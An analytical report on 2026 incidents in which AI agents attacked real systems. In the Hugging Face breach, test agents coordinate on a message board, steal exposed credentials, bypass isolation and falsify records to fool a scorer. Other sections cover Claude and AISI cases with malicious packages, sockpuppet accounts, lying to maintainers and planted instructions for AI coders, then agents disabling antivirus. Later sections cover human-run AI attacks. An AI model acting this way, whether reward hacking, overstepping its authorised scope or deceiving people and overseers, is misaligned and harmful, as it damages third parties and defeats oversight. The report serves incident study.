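Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though not with its safeguards removed. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. METR understood that the research model was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour and was not a "helpful-only"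 model, meaning one that complies with any request.

### Warnings from May to early July

Agents at OpenAI had been improvising in this way for two months before the attack. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package store, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't open, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. By 13 May, more agents were finding such notes and adding their own. One that needed the same database searched for it on Hugging Face using a stranger's Hugging Face access token, which had been exposed in public.

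By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed the forbidden access and the message board. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued until their traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July.

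OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, rebuilt the store, closed the route they had used, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand what it meant, but concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that agents taking them had just seized one of its own systems. That makes it much harder to call this general kind of event unforeseeable, although nobody could have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim.

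### From an unsolvable task to someone else's servers

Late on 8 July an agent concluded that its assigned bug could never produce the flag, because the program discarded the bug's output. It had noticed other agents using the same store, so it posted a request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the agents on this new message board were stuck in the same way. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

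The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer (the program that marks the test) would also check the record of each run to confirm that the agent had got its flag through the named vulnerability. They attacked Hugging Face to get past this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. According to METR, an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the flag.

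To pass, an agent needed a flag that it appeared to have obtained honestly. That meant fooling the scorer, which required knowing how the scorer worked. Records of other test runs might show this. On 9 July the agent that had started the board found a promising dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a very similar test. The dataset's owner had restricted access, so the agent asked whether anyone on the board had a login.

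The next morning another agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. For the rest of that day, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few of these requests succeeded. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. During the break-in, agents also bypassed their isolation and falsified some of the records of their actions.

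None of these steps requires a wish to harm Hugging Face. Each serves the one before it, back to the task that OpenAI set. An agent with such a goal always has a reason to go further, and will stop only at a limit it respects. Reward hacking becomes intrusion when a model that cheats on tests finds that what it needs to cheat is on someone else's computer.

### What the agents took and altered

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied a 731-megabyte private file of test material, some results from internal databases, and rows from private datasets. They also collected many credentials, including keys to the company's private network, its cloud accounts and its internal messaging system.

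The agents took more than they altered. They created their own workloads on Hugging Face's servers. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change, but nobody merged it and it never reached a released product. Agents also copied some of the private data into public Hugging Face repositories, encrypting at least part of it first. Neither report describes a sale, a ransom demand or the destruction of Hugging Face's data.

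These figures come from OpenAI, whose agents carried out the break-in. METR had agreed not to assess how far the compromise went, so its report can't be used to check the figures.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. They took over a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open, and stored what they collected in an account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

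### How the outside investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked from a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions, and many are millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

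On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. These turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their source. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to an agent in the set.

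From this material METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Both are small shares of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The 1,200 were mostly agents with hopeless tasks rather than a random sample, and OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to end up on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

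Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the analysis agent for a second opinion, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no case of the model lying to the investigators but could not rule it out.

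OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the investigators did not examine the warnings in May or what the agents did after losing access to Hugging Face. Their agreement covered seven questions and excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators submitted more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty, and the report paraphrases the rest.

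OpenAI's influence over the questions and the findings makes it fair to ask whether METR's investigation was independent. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced judgement calls in the drafting. They still stand by their conclusions. They also say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, and that it gave them more data when they complained of gaps.

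That reply is reasonable and supports the report's account of the week of the attack, but it can't supply the missing information on topics that OpenAI ruled out.

### What the agents were looking for

To study the agents' motives, the investigators had the analysis model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. The model labelled every reason each agent gave, so one agent could have several labels.

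| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other test runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model also labeled each agent with a main reason. For about 60% this was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

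OpenAI maintains that the agents were after the solutions. METR's account fits the circumstances better, because many of these agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and would have had no reason to steal solutions they believed didn't exist. But the two accounts are closer than they look. A record of someone else's test run might contain a solution and also show how the scorer treated it. The agents wanted to pass, and most of them seem to have been after both kinds of information.

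Wanting to pass does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. Other agents recruited them, usually choosing ones that had little budget left or that had already seen their flag and so, the recruiters thought, could no longer pass honestly. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have left the risk to others, but METR noticed hardly any such free-riding.

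The agents may have been treating strangers on a message board as colleagues. OpenAI says it trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and that this habit carried over to an unauthorised channel.

Agents giving each other orders complicates the NIST, NSA and CISA test for uninstructed action. A quarter of the sampled agents joined at least partly because another agent had given them a job, and one organiser sent out hundreds of assignments. No human or outside attacker wrote those orders, so the attack as a whole was uninstructed. But an investigator who had only one of those agents' transcripts would find an order in it, and might assume a criminal had written it.

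### What training had rewarded

METR couldn't examine the causes in training, so the only evidence about them comes from OpenAI. The company reviewed old training runs and found several cases in which a model had gone outside the bounds of its task and earned a reward for it. In one, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, submitted that as its own work, and scored well. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time, which also earned a reward.

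Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so each of these successes made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, and that probing of systems outside the task also became more common in one of them. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious ones, such as those passing on data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

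This is the best support yet for the claim that training helps cause such accidents, and it comes from a company with little reason to invent it, but it isn't proof. OpenAI showed that the habits grew during training and that some instances of them were rewarded, but it did not show that the attack depended on them. One way to test this would be to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same impossible tasks, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Outsiders could not question the original model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

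On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store. This suggests that the tendency to attack infrastructure isn't peculiar to one model, although both models came from the same developer and were taking the same kind of test. But OpenAI says this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold during ExploitGym when a model runs with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. If this early result holds up, training produced a readiness to break in when nothing in the setting discouraged it, more than a fixed tendency to do so.

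### Whether the agents knew the conduct was unwanted

Judging by their notes, many of the agents seem to have known that they weren't authorized to attack Hugging Face. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. The detailed check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that such remarks were common but too few to estimate their frequency.

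In Shah and colleagues' terms, these agents were misaligned rather than mistaken, because nobody had misled them into thinking that Hugging Face was a mock-up.

A few agents held back from some actions. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away. It is the only agent in the report that refused outright. Another realised that a key it held could shut down or delete Hugging Face's servers, and left that key alone while continuing to use its other stolen credentials. A third found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board whether it should. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email appears from its name to be the one that had found the stolen credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face's servers.

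These scruples seem to have changed what the agents did, but they were oddly placed. An agent that ruled out sending a polite email was still willing to break into computer systems. Overall, METR found that ethical doubts only rarely limited what the agents did.

None of the agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. One agent found an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the message board.

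Agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks at both companies, and they falsified records as part of an effort to deceive the scorer, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. This last finding is less certain than most of the others because it relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played down a deceptive act in at least one transcript.

### How a human thief would have differed

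Hugging Face became a target because one agent thought that a dataset there might be useful for a test. Some agents also thought that the scorer or their target programs might be running on Hugging Face's servers, and METR could not work out why they thought so. Thieves, by contrast, usually pick victims who have something worth selling or look easy to rob. A company that judged its risk by asking who would profit from robbing it would have missed this danger. It would have done better to ask whether it held anything that might be useful to an AI system for its task, and a company that hosts AI datasets holds a great many such things.

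The closer human parallel may be a spy, since both look for information and neither asks for a ransom. But a spy would keep stolen information secret, while the agents posted live Hugging Face credentials on a board that any other agent could read and moved private data through public repositories. They also had credentials for a company's cloud accounts and messaging system, which a criminal could have sold. Neither report describes the agents using these for anything except gaining further access and searching for material about the test. This is only partly reassuring for the victim, because careless handling can expose data to people with worse intentions.

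The agents differed most from a burglar in why they stopped. A burglar leaves when he has enough or fears that someone is coming. The agents had no clear point at which they had enough, because many were searching for anything useful, and fear of arrest played no part. The busiest organiser on the board appears to have stopped pursuing the attack after its helpers found no link between Hugging Face's servers and the test. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every leading coordinator of the attack. METR thinks an outside process shut them down but doesn't know what it was, so the largest single reduction in the attack may not have resulted from anyone's defences.

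In principle, telling the agents that nobody was checking could also have stopped most of them, though this would not work on a thief. They already had what they needed to submit, and kept going only because they thought the scorer would reject the flags. Without that belief, most would have had no reason to go near Hugging Face, though they would still have cheated on the test.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them found that a service it had been using no longer responded, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

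## Whether faulty test setups or the agents' own choices explain the other incidents

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach Hugging Face. In several other incidents of 2026, the agents didn't have to break out, because somebody had misconfigured a test or deliberately connected it to the internet. The best case for blaming these incidents on human error alone is in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where the company judges that its own incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

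An open connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's server, but not why it went in. To separate the effect of the setup from the agent's own choice, it helps to ask whether a careful human security tester with the same instructions, looking at the same screen, would have made the same mistake. If so, the setup is to blame; otherwise, it only provided the opportunity.

### Agents told that they had no internet access

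After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for cases where a model had reached the internet. It found six runs in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a security firm that builds and runs such tests for AI developers. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise where the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of data.

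Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses with its public models, though the models kept their safety training.

Four of the six runs went wrong because Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in with basic techniques. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. OpenAI (2026) describes what sounds like the same accident. One of its models was playing capture-the-flag at Irregular and had also been told that it was offline. It broke into a real website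 with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI adds that Irregular has reported related incidents in the same environment involving other labs.

When models from competing developers make the same mistake in one firm's tests, the tests are the most likely cause. A human tester might well have made it too, since the name was right and the people running the exercise had ruled out the internet.

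What Opus 4.7 did next is harder to excuse. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later gives that as the reason in every run where a model recognised a real system and kept going, but its own description of the four runs supports this for only two. A careful tester who realised that the data was live would have stopped and called whoever was running the exercise, and one who suspected that the company had agreed to take part would still have checked.

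Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, had doubts much earlier. In its scenario, a fictional company's setup guide for new staff included a step to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude planned to publish a malicious package under that name in a public registry so that the company's machines would install it. Early on, it noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution."

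It then argued itself out of the doubt. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The authorities and the date were both genuine. The date presumably looked wrong because a model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model.

To publish the package, Claude needed an email address for the registry, and the email provider required a phone number. Claude tried several ways to get money for a number, failed, and finally found a provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to these lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test.

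The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude's code sent back the company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into its systems. When automated scanners began to install the package, Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Going ahead on the real internet was a much worse mistake than holding back in a simulation would have been. Holding back would have lost Claude a flag, whereas going ahead caused strangers to run its malware. A careful tester with any serious doubt would have assumed that the internet was real. Anthropic gave Claude the false belief that it was in a simulation, but Claude maintained that belief by explaining away good evidence against it.

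The sixth run involved an unreleased research model, the newest of the three. When it couldn't reach its target, it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, because the newest model behaved best. But it acknowledges that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and each model had a different scenario. The research model wasn't very careful either. Few human testers would scan 9,000 machines to find a substitute for one that didn't respond, and Anthropic concedes that the model went further than the company would have liked.

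### Agents with internet access on purpose

Such a false statement about the internet can't explain the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran the comparison 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, OpenAI reports, but AISI didn't tell the agents what they could and couldn't do online.

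In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI catalogued none in the 44 runs of the other five models. An open internet connection can't be the whole explanation if most of the models that had one didn't misuse it, although some of those five may simply have lacked the skill to do so.

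In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a project that it apparently mistook for one connected to the exercise, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. The agent proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. It looked up the project's maintainers, emailed them under invented names, and created a second account to endorse its own work. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding agent that might read them. When a suspicious member of the public tested the code in a sealed environment, the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

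Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, SC Media reports. According to The Record, the agent then rewrote its code's history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident. It had its second account vouch for the code, timing the comment to look independent, and then publicly thanked that account for verifying it. The maintainer refused the change, and the whole episode lasted about a day and a half.

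AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed and can't say with confidence whether the model thought these people were real. If the agent took them for characters in an exercise, lying to them was part of the exercise, much like breaking into a mock server. But the initial mistake about the project doesn't explain the cover-up. By then somebody had objected in public, which should have made the agent ask whether it had the right project. A human tester would have withdrawn the code and apologised.

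AISI also made a mistake in some of its prompts. In a number of runs, the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. These agents were in much the same position as the ones with impossible tasks that attacked Hugging Face, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. But in some runs the agent went beyond the scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. This is the strongest evidence from live incidents that the setup alone isn't to blame, though the comparison is rough because AISI didn't plan it and it involved few runs.

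GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and tried to get around limits on accounts and requests. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work. It didn't deceive anyone, and it was trying to get into the simulated network it had permission to attack. A careful tester would still have left the token alone, because nobody had given it to them.

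Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and disabled classifiers attacked real targets. AISI more or less agrees that it should have foreseen this, admitting that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. But an event can be foreseeable because of how an agent tends to behave. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people because, until then, it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction, which a professional tester wouldn't need. AISI's own language has moved toward explaining the incident by the agents' behavior. In October it titled a follow-up post "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident".

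### What happened when AISI changed the instructions

The live incidents differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so AISI built a simulation based on them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model in the simulation with the cyber classifiers off and no access to live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra did many of the things Mythos 5 had done in July. It invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

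Completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. The gap between Astra and Sol may therefore overstate the difference in their willingness to attack, and GPT-5.5's result of zero isn't evidence of restraint.

AISI then tightened the instructions and limited the agent to a list of local systems, as Help Net Security reports, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets on the simulated internet. Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained the scope. Clearer instructions may well prevent many such attacks, but they did not prevent all of Astra's.

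Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An agent that asks has recognised that it may lack permission, so its later attack is hard to attribute to ignorance. "Use your best judgement" is a very poor answer to a request for permission to attack, but a careful person would have asked again or not attacked.

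AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was simulated. Such signs could bias the result either way, by making a model less restrained because the victims are fake, or better behaved than usual because it may be in a test. AISI therefore says only that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In the safety document released with Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a security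 vendor, complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering results from outside testers, though the safety document included them.

Both sets of results could be accurate. An agent may respect a clearly marked target in one test, but in another treat somebody else's software as a legitimate way to reach the goal. If so, the setup matters a great deal because it brings out a tendency the model already has, and a score of zero in one test is weak evidence about how the model will behave in a different one.

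Models other than Astra and Mythos 5 also show this tendency. In July AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat in at least some of its cyber tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%. Most such cheating presumably stays inside the test and harms nobody, but it involves the same disregard for limits.

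### Agents doing ordinary office work

All the agents discussed so far had been asked to hack something. An agent with permission to attack one machine might extend that permission to others, in which case these incidents would be specific to security testing. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* helps test this explanation because its agents were given office work.

Irregular's credibility is compromised in some respects. It makes its money testing AI models, so it benefits if companies worry about them. It also ran the test environment behind the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and failed to contain the agents there after warning other companies to plan for agents that turn into attackers. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April, a month after Irregular had published these experiments.

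For the experiments, Irregular built a real network with servers and applications for an invented company, and set up agents based on publicly available models from the leading developers. It gave the agents no instructions about security. In one scenario, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive and the date of the handover, which were in a report on the company's internal wiki. A managing agent passed the request to an analyst agent. The analyst found that only administrators could open the report, so it apologised and gave up.

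Irregular had told the managing agent not to take no for an answer and to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles. The agent invented an emergency. In different runs, it told the analyst that the board was furious and ordered it to use every exploit and vulnerability, although no human had mentioned the board or vulnerabilities. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki software, gave itself administrator access, and fetched the report.

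Nobody had misinformed these agents. The access restriction was real, and the analyst agent had described it accurately before breaking through it. A human researcher under the same orders would have told the user that the report was confidential, perhaps after asking an administrator for access. Irregular's prompts were pushy, but the firm says that companies commonly use such wording because it improves performance. If the prompt counts as a configuration error, so does any instruction that doesn't list everything the agent mustn't do, and no employer writes such lists for people.

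Irregular's other two scenarios are less helpful here because they began with a malicious user. In one, an intruder asked a backup agent to download a file that was really malware. Antivirus software blocked it, and the agent usually refused to continue. In at least one run, however, the agent found an administrator's password in an unrelated script and used it to turn off the antivirus. In the other, a user falsely claimed that management had approved a social media post containing a password. The agents refused in most runs, but in some they disguised the password to get it past a filter. In both scenarios the user supplied the harmful aim, but the agents decided on their own to defeat the security controls.

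Irregular doesn't report how many times it ran each scenario, how often the agents broke through, or which models it used. The experiments therefore show that ordinary instructions can lead to an attack, but not that this is common.

In April, a coding agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules by using a stray access token to delete data, which shows that something similar can happen at a real company. The agent was a commercial tool, not a test version, and nobody had told it that its surroundings were fake. A careful engineer would have reported the credential problem and asked before deleting anything with that token. The agent may not have foreseen how much it would erase, and the token should never have allowed so much, but neither error caused the agent to break the rules.

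Irregular cites two more cases from outside its experiments. In February 2026, a coding agent was asked to authenticate while trying to stop a web server, and found another way to get full control of the machine. Irregular's source is a Reddit post, so the case deserves less weight than PocketOS. In the other case, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

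Much less is clear about the break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security, which lists the case among incidents that occurred during testing. An agent collecting statistics could open a confidential file because someone had published it by mistake, as could a careful human. If the agent instead knowingly got past a barrier, the case would resemble Irregular's wiki experiment. "Broken into" suggests there was a barrier, but to classify the case an investigator would need to know the agent's task, its limits and its reasoning at the time.

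### Which cases the setup explains

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, rated three of the summer's incidents Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. It argues that in each one, a model broke through boundaries and acted on real systems without specific authorisation. The rating may be a fair measure of how far the events went, but it doesn't show whether an agent knew what it was doing, and the cases differ widely on that point.

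| Case | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Misinformed agent | It had been told that it was offline, and the real site's name matched the target's |
| Anthropic's research model | Misinformed agent, though a reckless one | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misinformed at first; afterwards it ignored a limit that it had reason to see | It carried on in all four runs after recognising a real company |
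| Mythos 5's malicious package | Can't be settled | It identified the danger, then dismissed it on weak grounds |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Can't be settled, but the setup alone doesn't explain it | It covered its tracks after a public warning, and may have thought the people were fictional |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Probably crossed an implicit limit | It used a stranger's token, though AISI had set no rules for using the internet |
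| PocketOS | Crossed a known limit | Its instructions contained explicit safety rules |
| Medicare portal | Can't be settled | The files it reached don't reveal its task or what it knew |

Only some of these incidents were purely configuration errors, but human error contributed to nearly all of them, and people will keep making such errors. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration in a later AISI test placed two Astra models further inside a simulated company network than the researchers had intended. The models had no internet access in that test, so the mistake affected only what the test measured.

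Some of the unsettled cases could still be resolved. Anthropic is discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models, and AISI plans a METR review of its own incident. With access to Mythos 5, investigators could rerun the package scenario in a sealed copy, leaving out the sentence that told the model it had no internet access. If the model then declined to publish the package, the false sentence would explain most of what it did. If it still published the package, Anthropic would have to look for the cause in the model.

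## How people use AI agents to attack on purpose

When a criminal or a spy runs an AI agent, a person sets the aim, so nobody has to look for it in the agent's notes. How much that person does afterwards varies. Some attackers approve every stage of a break-in, while others set a goal and check on progress later.

Attackers don't publish the instructions they give AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from security companies that watched an attack from outside, AI companies that read a suspicious customer's traffic, and servers that attackers left open to the internet by mistake. This evidence is usually much clearer about what the software did than about what the person did.

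### Attackers who approve each stage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest account of a closely supervised attack. In September 2025 the company found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

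People picked the targets and then had to persuade Claude to take part, because Anthropic trains it to refuse such work. They claimed to be security professionals running defensive tests and split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

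The person spent those minutes deciding whether to go on. People approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen logins to get further in, and the final choice of what data to take and keep. The 80 to 90% therefore measures the AI's share of the labour and gives little indication of who was in control. Anthropic obscures this distinction when it calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", since by its own account people intervened whenever the operation was about to become more serious.

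People also had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The exact percentage is doubtful because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Its records would leave out hours that people spent planning or using other tools, so the human share may have been larger. The company based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests but published no calculation. It also named no victims, gave no technical traces for other companies to look for in their logs, and did not explain why it blames the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check much of its account. The claim that software did most of the typing is easier to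 believe, because at its peak the group sent several requests per second for long stretches.

In August 2025 Anthropic had reported on an earlier data extortion campaign. The attacker got in through remote-access connections that were already compromised, and Anthropic says people were still "very much in the loop directing operations". Attackers can also give AI even less autonomy and use it only to develop their tools. In June 2026, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, researchers discovered somebody using commercial AI to build and test tools for evading security software, while people continued to run the operation.

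### Attackers who plan a campaign and let agents run it

The attack on PaperCut, a print management program used by organisations, was much larger and less closely supervised. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, traced it to one attacker who probably speaks Russian. On 31 August 2026, four days after PaperCut published a security advisory, the attacker began using AI to turn the published flaws into a working attack. The attacker went from an empty workspace to controlling a real victim's server in just under four hours.

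The next morning the attacker launched hundreds of agents, which got into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds. By the evening of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that owned them and arranged for investigators to warn victims.

GreyNoise attributes most of the steps to "the adversary", which could mean the person or the software, so it is hard to tell how much the person did. A few human decisions are visible, though. Early on, the software stopped to ask permission to continue. The attacker also had a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns. The security firm Blackpoint Cyber examined the operator's exposed files in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* and found that the agents' running notes recorded "user interruptions" alongside completed work and ideas for the next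 attempt, so somebody was watching and occasionally stepped in.

The attacker seems to have limited the pace of the attacks. They gained full control of an organisation's network in only 12 cases. Each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes once the work began, but the attacker took days to get round to some victims. GreyNoise doesn't know why the attacker wanted this access. They may have planned to sell it, steal data or demand ransoms.

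### Attackers who name a goal and wait

ARTEX needs even less supervision. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it for free in July 2026 so that security teams could test their own systems. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator gives it a target and an objective. ARTEX splits the objective into tasks, assigns them to specialised agents, and shows their progress on a dashboard where the operator can step in. It has no built-in language model and works with whichever one the operator connects. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

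The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX servers whose operators had left their entire databases open, including the instructions they had typed. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the operators mostly set a goal and checked on progress, occasionally changing priorities. These operators may not be typical, because people careless enough to expose their own databases may also supervise their agents less than other criminals do.

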